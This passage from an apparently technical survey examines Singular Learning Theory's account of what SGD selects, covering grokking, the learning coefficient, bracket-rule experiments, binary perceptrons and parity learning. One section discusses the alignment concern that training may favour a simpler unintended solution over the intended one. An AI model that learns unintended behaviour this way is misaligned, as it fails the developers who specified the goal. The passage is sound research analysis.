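The measurements fit the account better than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues trained networks from 100 random seeds and used SGLD to estimate λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak while test accuracy was still low, then fell as test accuracy climbed. They trust comparisons between these estimates, but not their absolute values. The trace of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, rose and fell with λ through the transition, then increased again while λ kept falling. The estimate would also fall if some other cause moved the network to the general solution.

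### Predicting the waiting time

If free energy drives grokking, it might also determine how long grokking takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) borrows a law from chemistry in which reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. Its hypothesis is that the logarithm of the waiting time changes linearly with the free energy difference between the memorizing network and the generalizing one.

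Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. Among those 168, the logarithm of the waiting time fell as the change in free energy increased, but the fit explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada counts this negative slope as support, although the paper's printed formula predicts a positive one. The paper's definition of the change in free energy also conflicts with the sign given for it, so it is unclear whether larger drops went with longer or shorter waits. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok removes the longest waits, which could also distort the slope.

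A second test used 60 runs of the toy model of superposition. This time the slope was positive, but a cruder method of detecting transitions made it negative, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

In the chemical law, as in the earlier two-well example, the time to escape from a well depends on the height of the barrier, not on how far the destination lies below the starting point. Neither test measured barrier height. Lakkapragada lists measuring free-energy barriers as future work.

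The paper also reports in a footnote that a wide network that memorized a wave had a lower estimated λ than a linear model built from the right wave functions. The two models have different parameters, so this comparison does not test selection within one network, but it shows that the more general solution need not have the lower λ.

### A phase transition in the posterior

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) avoids the problem of timing by studying networks trained to equilibrium with Langevin dynamics. These networks are samples from the posterior. In this paper, grokking means a sudden change in the posterior as the number of examples, the width or the assumed noise σ² changes. Lowering the noise has much the same effect as adding examples.

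For modular addition, each hidden unit's input weights can be written as a sum of waves. At each frequency, the negative log posterior has a minimum at zero amplitude, where the unit contributes nothing to the task, and other minima at nonzero amplitudes, where the unit carries a useful wave. The prior favours small amplitudes, while the data favour large ones with a strength proportional to the square of the network's remaining error.

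As the noise falls, the useful minima become as deep as the one at zero, and some units specialize to waves. This reduces the error, which weakens the advantage of specializing, so the two kinds of minimum stay equally deep over a range of noise values. Similarly, when water vapour is compressed, droplets form, the pressure stops rising, and liquid and vapour coexist. With p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at σ² ≈ 0.175, where nearly every unit has specialized. The error falls by 30% over this range.

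Rubin and colleagues obtained these values by solving their equations numerically, after adding a special weight penalty that lets them treat each frequency separately. The calculation uses all p² pairs, so it has no test set. It also has no memorizing solution. A memorizing network has nearly zero training loss, but before the transition the average output reflects essentially nothing about the target. The theory therefore describes a switch from not fitting the data to beginning to fit it, not one between two solutions that fit equally well.

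The experiments with trained networks used a different task, where the target was a linear function plus a cubic correction. Across 200 networks, the cubic part began to appear near σ² = 0.18, and agreement with theory improved as the networks got larger. The networks needed 3,000 examples, while the corresponding Gaussian process would need about 500,000. Feature learning can thus change the posterior, which the Gaussian-process comparisons with SGD on MNIST could not show.

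Researchers dispute whether grokking is a first-order transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists a rival account in which the network relaxes slowly, like a glass, without a phase transition. It also notes that delayed generalization and sudden reorganization do not by themselves imply a particular kind of transition.

### Weight decay and the size of the starting weights

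Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step. It acts as a Gaussian prior, so it partly fits the Bayesian account. But combined with large starting weights, it can produce grokking without any difference in λ.

The diagonal linear network that fits w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 shows how. Suppose the true rule is (0, 1). Without weight decay, a start of size α = 10 leads to (0.4, 0.8) and stays there. If we add μ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, the products uᵢvᵢ, which gradient flow otherwise conserves, shrink as exp(−2μt). For small μ, the solution at time t is then close to the one that a start of size α exp(−μt) would have reached. The earlier table of starting sizes becomes a timeline, here with μ = 0.001:

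| Time | Equivalent starting size | w₁ (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| soon after the start | 10 | 0.400 |
| 2,300 | 1 | 0.394 |
| 4,600 | 0.1 | 0.097 |
| 6,900 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The network fits its training example almost at once. Its error on the input (1, 0) barely changes until time 2,300 and then drops to a quarter by time 4,600. Every solution of the equation has λ = 1/2, so λ does not affect the delay or the final result.

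For modular addition, *Why Do You Grok?*, a 2024 paper by Mohamadi and colleagues, gives a related explanation. Early in training, the network behaves like a kernel model, whose features are fixed. The paper proves that a kernel model that treats all the numbers alike must see at least a constant fraction of all pairs to generalize. After training leaves this regime, a quadratic network with zero training loss generalizes from substantially fewer pairs if its largest weight is small enough.

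This explains the order in which the solutions appear, which is a problem for the free-energy theory, because early training cannot reach the general solution however high its posterior probability. Rubin and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Varma and colleagues that the general solution is more efficient but slower to learn.

Weight decay probably does not explain every case. In the main runs by Cullen and colleagues, the weight decay was 0.00001 and the learning rate was 0.0001. At those settings, decay applied directly to the weights would shrink them by less than 0.1% over 900,000 steps. But some versions of Adam add the decay to the gradient before rescaling the gradient, which can make the effect much larger once the loss gradient is tiny.

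### Counting over many neurons

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection, about the free energy itself, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts Watanabe's theorem but argues that real networks have far too many parameters for the large-n formula to apply. His main example is a mean-field theory of modular addition with squared loss. He doesn't name the paper he relies on, but it is almost certainly the one by Rubin and colleagues, because an earlier forum discussion, *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, credits them with a mean-field explanation of grokking on the same task.

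In the mean-field theory, each hidden unit draws its input weights independently from one fixed distribution. The free energy is then approximately the number of units times a constant that depends on this distribution. Vaintrob points out that the constant comes from an integral over many weight settings. No single singular point determines it, and unlike λ, it need not be rational. For example, if each of 1,000 units contributes 3.7 nats, the total is 3,700 nats, and an error of 0.1 nats per unit changes the total by 100 nats.

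He also claims that experiments confirm the theory's exact predictions. This overstates the evidence for modular addition, where Rubin and colleagues report only that their results are consistent with Gromov's earlier experiments. They ran their own experimental test on the cubic task.

The second part of the objection is that a tiny change to a model can remove an exact singularity. For example, the model with K = w₁² + 0.000001 w₂², where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, is regular and has λ = 1. But at n = 10,000 the data hardly constrain w₂, so the free energy grows as though λ were 1/2. w₂ starts to affect this growth only at around a million examples. A network that approximates a singular model will usually have many directions that the data hardly constrain, so the true λ is a poor guide to its behaviour at realistic n.

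In one of Lakkapragada's measurements, SGLD underestimated λ for polynomials of degree d, which are regular models with λ = (d + 1)/2. The estimates were especially low when the inputs came from a narrow interval, probably because high powers hardly affect the output there. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ by 1 changes the output by less than 10⁻³⁰. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients give the same function on a narrow interval, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

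Vaintrob's second example is a network that learns to write a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. In real networks, the i-th largest singular value of a weight matrix often falls off roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the hundredth value is 0.16 times the first and the thousandth is 0.06 times the first, so there is no clear gap between the large values and those small enough to treat as zero. Vaintrob says that treating the smaller values as zero anyway gives the wrong free energy even to first order, though he leaves out most of the mathematics.

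He still values the SGLD estimates as measurements of how the loss responds to noise. In his work with Nina Panickssery, the estimates tracked the difference between memorizing and generalizing networks. On his view, the peak that Cullen and colleagues observed can be real and informative even if λ log n is the wrong formula for the free energy. His objection doesn't settle whether SGD follows the posterior, but it makes that question harder to test, because researchers must first calculate what the posterior favours.

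### Two rules for brackets

A more direct test is to change λ on purpose and see whether training responds. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet did this with transformers that classify sequences of brackets, using a task from Li and colleagues. The correct label is "true" if every bracket closes properly, as in "(())". The training data leave out all sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly:

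- Nested accepts a sequence only if the brackets close properly.
- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets.

A network's accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned. Nested rejects all of them and scores 100%, while Equal-Count accepts all of them and scores 0%. Li and colleagues found that separately trained networks cluster around the two rules, in proportions that depend on the architecture, regularization and random initialization.

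Wang and Murfet estimated how much λ at each solution would change if a given training sequence became slightly more common. They call this rate of change a susceptibility. Adding sequences that raise λ more for Equal-Count than for Nested should make Nested more likely, and vice versa. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change to each sequence's weight in the training data is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

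Measurements on 30 networks identified two kinds of sequence. "Almost nested" sequences are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences have one extra pair of identical brackets, and the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets for more of their length. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them gives the network no direct information about which rule is right.

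| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | raise it for Nested | rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | raise it for Equal-Count | fell for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

Each accuracy is an average over 100 newly trained networks. With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 learned Equal-Count. With more "almost equal" sequences, Nested became more common. The second intervention did not change λ as planned, which Wang and Murfet attribute to using a linear approximation for a large change in the data. But the gap between the two coefficients still moved in the intended direction, and in both interventions the solutions the networks learned shifted with that gap.

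This is some of the best evidence that λ helps predict what SGD selects, because the prediction came before the training runs. It does not show that SGD samples the posterior. If every network followed one rule cleanly, an average of 0.310 would mean that 31% learned Nested, or odds of 2.2 to 1 against it. If SGD sampled the posterior, a difference of only 0.09 in λ would produce those odds at n = 10,000. A difference of 1 would make them 10,000 to 1, and nearly every network would learn the same rule. It would be a coincidence for the two values of λ to be as close as 0.09. It is more likely that the random initialization determines which rule a network learns, and that λ is related to how many initializations lead to each rule.

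Learning speed could also explain the result, because extra "almost nested" sequences may make Nested slower to learn. A useful control would be to add sequences that make Nested slower to learn without changing the gap in λ. *Patterning* also assumes that SGD finds the solutions that the posterior favours, and calls this a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

### When the simpler solution is the wrong one

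Bracket matching is a small example of a worry about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Most alignment methods work by choosing what the system trains on. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods can fail even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

The argument uses the earlier crossover calculation. Suppose region V contains the solution the developers intended, which is accurate but complex, and region U contains an unintended solution that is simpler but slightly less accurate. With too little data, a Bayesian learner would choose the unintended solution even though the data favour the intended one.

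To apply this to trained networks, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues further hypothesize that SGD finds parameters to which the posterior gives high probability, and that the parameters it favors at step t match those favored by the posterior for some number of examples that grows with t. Training would then favor U for some interval of steps. They acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters.

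Grokking is evidence against this hypothesis. On the free-energy account, training reaches the more complex solution first and the simpler one later, whereas the posterior moves towards more complex solutions as n grows. A developer who stopped training early would then get a solution that is too complex rather than too simple.

The bracket task poses a harder problem than the argument describes. Nested and Equal-Count have the same loss, so more data of the same kind would never give the rule with the higher λ a larger posterior probability than the other. About two thirds of the networks trained on the original data learned Equal-Count, which is the wrong rule if the goal is properly nested brackets. Adding some of the omitted sequences would fix this, because the two rules would then differ in loss, but the developers must know which sequences are missing.

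We can conclude that an unintended solution can fit the training data perfectly without assuming anything about SGD, but we need an assumption about SGD to conclude that training will select that solution because it is simpler.

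## The binary perceptron and parity: favoured solutions that training does not reach

Two standard problems show how badly training can fail to find the solutions the posterior favours. In the binary perceptron, efficient algorithms find a kind of solution that makes up a vanishing share of the posterior. In parity, the posterior favours the right rule after a few thousand examples, but gradient descent has to process vastly more to find it.

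### Storing random patterns with binary weights

A perceptron is a single unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In the binary perceptron, each of the n weights is +1 or −1, and the weights must reproduce the random labels of m random patterns. Multiplying every pattern by its label reduces the task to making all m weighted sums positive. Solutions almost never exist when the density of patterns, α = m/n, exceeds about 0.833. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, recount that physicists predicted this limit in 1989 and that mathematicians proved it only recently.

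As with Pakman and colleagues' binary networks, we can measure free energy by counting the weight settings that fit every pattern. With a uniform prior, a posterior sample is a random solution, which researchers call typical. The learning coefficient plays no role because the weights are discrete.

Many proofs concern a symmetric variant, in which each sum must lie between −κ√n and κ√n for some margin κ. This variant is easier to analyse because flipping the sign of every weight in a solution gives another solution.

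### Typical solutions are isolated

A typical solution has no other solution nearby. In a perceptron with 10,001 weights and 5,000 patterns, where every entry is +1 or −1, each sum is an odd number with a typical size of about 100. If the sums follow a bell curve cut off at zero, about 80 of them equal exactly 1. Flipping one weight moves each sum up or down by 2, so each of these 80 patterns has a probability of about one half of being misclassified. The chance that all 80 stay correctly classified is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴, so it is very unlikely that any of the 10,001 possible flips gives another solution.

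Flipping several weights at once gives many more candidates but also breaks more patterns. In Gong and Li's argument, a candidate that differs from the solution in k weights contributes at most about exp(−c√(nk)), where c is a constant. If k is a small enough fraction of n, this factor more than offsets the number of ways to choose the k weights.

Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, predicted that typical solutions of the original model are isolated. They used the replica method, a technique from physics that often gives correct answers but does not prove them. They calculated how many solutions lie at each distance from a typical one and found that, at every density, there are no others within a radius proportional to n. They attributed the problem's computational hardness to this isolation.

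Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved isolation for the symmetric variant at every density below its capacity. Their proof assumes that a certain function has a single critical point in part of its range, which they checked only by plotting the function. The proof starts from a planted model, in which one picks the solution first and then draws patterns that it fits. Isolation is easier to prove there, and it carries over to ordinary instances because the number of solutions stays close to its average.

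That last step fails for the original perceptron, where researchers expect the number of solutions to be exponentially smaller than its average. Gong and Li avoid the comparison by letting the number of patterns vary at random, which makes different kinds of constraint independent, and then bounding the share of solutions with close neighbours without knowing how many solutions there are. Their theorem covers both variants, at every margin and every density where solutions exist.

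### Algorithms find the exceptions

*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) describes four heuristic algorithms that solve random instances of the original model up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75, in time that grows almost in proportion to the size of the input. The isolation of typical solutions suggests that a search changing a few weights at a time should get stuck, but the solutions these algorithms find are not typical. Starting from one of them, Baldassi and colleagues could flip one weight at a time, reaching another solution at every step, until they had changed a sizeable fraction of the weights.

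To study these solutions, they defined the local entropy of a solution w:

S(d) = (1/n) log N(w, d)

Here N(w, d) is the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the weights. Baldassi and colleagues then repeated the replica calculation with extra weight on solutions that have many neighbours. This gave dense clusters of solutions at every density below capacity. Near the core of a cluster, the number of solutions grows with distance almost as fast as the number of all weight settings. Above a density of about 0.77, the calculation becomes unreliable at some distances, and they speculate that the dense cores become isolated from each other and hard to find.

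Local entropy is essentially local free energy with the sign reversed, so the solutions that free energy favours depend on whether we compare small regions or all solutions of each kind. Suppose that a perceptron has e³⁰⁰ isolated solutions and one dense cluster of e²⁰⁰ solutions. The cluster's free energy is 200 nats lower than that of the region around any single isolated solution. But a posterior sample lands in the cluster with a probability of only e⁻¹⁰⁰, because there are so many more isolated solutions. The algorithms find solutions in the small regions with the lowest free energy, even though the posterior consists almost entirely of isolated solutions.

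Baldassi and colleagues also built a search that maximizes local entropy. This search solved instances up to a density of at least 0.65 in almost linear time. Simulated annealing, which slowly cools a Langevin-like random search, took exponentially long, much as the walker did at the ridge between two wells.

When another binary perceptron supplies the labels, the solutions that algorithms find make fewer errors on new patterns than typical solutions do. Pakman and colleagues saw a similar advantage for trained networks with binary weights. Baldassi and colleagues calculate that averaging the predictions of all solutions gives even fewer errors, so the posterior remains the best predictor even though the algorithms do not sample from it.

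### What is proved about the algorithms

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in a wide cluster, but only at low density. The algorithm, whose running time grows as n², sets most of the weights arbitrarily and then sets the rest in blocks. In each block, it chooses the sign of each weight by a vote among the patterns with the worst sums so far, using fewer patterns in each round. Because most weights are arbitrary, one can change them step by step and repair the rest, which yields a connected cluster of solutions. In the symmetric variant, some pairs of solutions in this cluster differ in every weight, and in the original model some differ in almost every weight.

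For the original model with a margin of zero, the construction in the proof works only up to a density of 0.0001, while heuristic algorithms reach 0.69 to 0.75 in simulations.

Other theorems rule out posterior sampling by stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024), in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, showed that no stable algorithm can sample approximately uniformly from the solutions of the symmetric variant, at any density. This left open whether a stable algorithm could find a few special isolated solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves that the probability of this is at most about 0.84. Gong and Li cite a stronger bound, which tends to zero, and combine it with their own theorem to show that, for the original model with Gaussian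 patterns, every stable algorithm that reliably finds a solution finds an atypical one.

At higher densities, stable algorithms may fail to find a solution even when one exists. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) proves this for the symmetric variant above a density of order κ² log₂(1/κ). For κ = 0.1 this expression is about 0.03, whereas solutions exist up to a density of 0.27, though the theorem leaves a constant factor open. Researchers call a range where solutions exist but no known efficient method finds them a gap between statistical and computational difficulty.

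Perkins and Xu wrote that if efficient algorithms always found such rare solutions, this would seriously challenge the belief that free energy can explain which problems are tractable. It would challenge theories of SGD less directly, because gradient descent cannot run on weights that are only +1 or −1, and random labels leave nothing to generalize. Baldassi and colleagues did train multilayer binary networks on MNIST and again reached a large connected cluster, with a test error of 1.25%, but they used a heuristic update rule rather than SGD.

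### Parity needs few examples

In a parity task, the input is a list of d bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner isn't told which k. If k is 4 and d is 200, there are about 65 million possible rules. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so 40 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. In general, about k log d examples are enough, according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022).

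A Bayesian neural network needs more, because the data must also pay for the precision of its weights. Compare a region that computes the parity with one that ignores the input and gives each label a probability of one half. Guessing costs log 2, or 0.693 nats, per example, and the parity solution costs almost nothing. If the parity solution's λ is higher by 500, then

F(parity) − F(guessing) ≈ 500 log n − 0.693 n

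This turns negative at about 6,300 examples. Memorizing the labels would not rescue the rival, for the same reason as in modular addition.

A difference of 500 is realistic. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that k + 1 rectified linear units in one hidden layer can compute any parity of k bits. For four bits out of 200, this means five units with 202 parameters each, or 1,010 parameters in total. Since λ is at most half the number of parameters, it cannot exceed 505. The next table repeats the calculation for other input sizes, with k = 4.

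| Input bits d | Extra λ of the parity solution, about | Examples at which parity has the lower free energy | d⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 2,900 | 100 million |
| 200 | 500 | 6,300 | 1.6 billion |
| 400 | 1,000 | 13,700 | 26 billion |

A prior that penalizes large weights would raise the values in the third column, perhaps severalfold. But the weights that parity requires grow with k, not d, so the prior would not change how slowly those values grow with d.

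### Gradients carry almost no information about parity

The last column of the table shows roughly how the number of gradient steps grows. It grows this way because any two different parities are uncorrelated. A network that uses three of the four correct bits and one wrong bit is right exactly half of the time, the same as guessing, so finding only some of the bits doesn't improve accuracy and can't guide the search.

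Michael Kearns made this precise in 1998 with the statistical-query model, in which the learner never sees individual examples and can only ask for the average of some function over the data, given with an error of up to τ. The gradient of the expected loss is such an average. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. With τ = 0.1, one query can therefore rule out at most 100 of the 65 million rules, and a learner may need 650,000 queries. A smaller τ lets each query rule out more rules, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the total number of examples stays near 65 million. Barak and colleagues give the general bound as order dᵏ queries at a constant error.

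They also trained networks on fresh random examples, with up to 30 input bits (d) and rules of two to four bits (k). Fifteen kinds of network learned these rules, including fully connected ones and a single unit with a sine activation. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the best the query bound allows. The exponent was larger on larger problems.

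The error stayed near 50% for most of a typical run and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that this drop did not come from a random search, such as Langevin dynamics might perform, eventually reaching the solution by chance. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some would in a random search. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times, even with different batches.

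They traced the progress to a small difference in the gradients, which they call a Fourier gap. For one rectified unit, the average gradient for an input depends on how strongly the unit's on–off state correlates with a parity. This is the parity of the rule's other k − 1 bits if the input belongs to the rule, and otherwise the parity of the rule's k bits plus that input, which usually has a weaker correlation. For a four-bit rule on 201 inputs and starting weights of +1 or −1, the two correlations are about 0.00014 and 0.000002, so the relevant weights grow slightly faster. Detecting an average of 0.00014 against sampling noise of order 1 takes some 50 million examples. Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples needed.

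### How far the limits extend

Shoshani and Shamir point out two weaknesses in the query bound. It lets an adversary choose the errors in the answers, whereas the errors in SGD are random. It also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, but in practice one particular parity, the product of all the bits, is hard to learn.

They prove a result without these weaknesses for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, trained by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise on a loss that rewards correlation with the label. For any fixed parity of k bits, with k large enough, the loss stays exponentially close to that of guessing unless the number of steps is exponential in k. The update has the same form as Langevin dynamics, so adding noise does not help. However, this loss has no lower bound and the method includes no prior, so the dynamics have no posterior to reach.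 The theorem is also far from practical sizes. With 2,000 inputs, 100 hidden units, noise of standard deviation 0.01 and a million steps, it covers only parities of about 1,330 bits or more.

No theorem can show that every gradient method fails to learn parities. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, learns a parity from noiseless labels in polynomial time. Shoshani and Shamir cite work showing that SGD can too, if the network and its starting weights are designed to imitate such a program. For ordinary networks, the query bound and the Fourier gap remain the usual explanation of why training fails to learn parities, and *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) relies on both in its account of earlier work.

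### Are practical tasks easier?

One objection is that natural data rarely pose problems like parity. For most useful rules, learning part of the rule already reduces the error, and training data often contain intermediate steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) shows how much such steps can help. Its task requires a sequence model to learn parities of three bits. Revealing part of the worked solution supplies one of the bits and leaves a parity of two. With 200 inputs, this reduces dᵏ from 8 million to 40,000. The model learned the task when training revealed solutions in this way, but failed with supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

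Gaps between Bayesian inference and gradient methods also occur in problems other than parity. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) studies them in models whose labels depend on only one or a few directions of the input. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) looks for a gap in ordinary two-layer networks. A teacher network with random weights labels random inputs, and a student with the same architecture learns from a number of examples comparable to the number of weights.

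With few examples, the posterior captures only combinations of the teacher's weights. Above a threshold number of examples, it favours a specialized solution, in which individual hidden units of the student align with those of the teacher and the test error falls. Barbier and colleagues derived this with replica calculations that they do not expect to be exact, though the results match the simulations well.

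Practical methods often failed to reach the specialized solution even where it dominated the posterior. For rectified linear units with equal output weights and 150 inputs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached it when started from the teacher's weights but not from a random start. The error of networks trained with Adam also stayed close to that of the unspecialized solution. When either method did reach the specialized solution, the time required grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

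This is better evidence about neural networks than parity, because nobody designed the teacher to be hard to learn. But the inputs are random numbers without the structure of images or text, and the gap depends on details of the network. With tanh units, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached the specialized solution from a random start. Adam did better when the teacher's output weights varied in size, as they do in trained networks. For Gaussian output weights, the simulations were too small to determine whether a gap remains.
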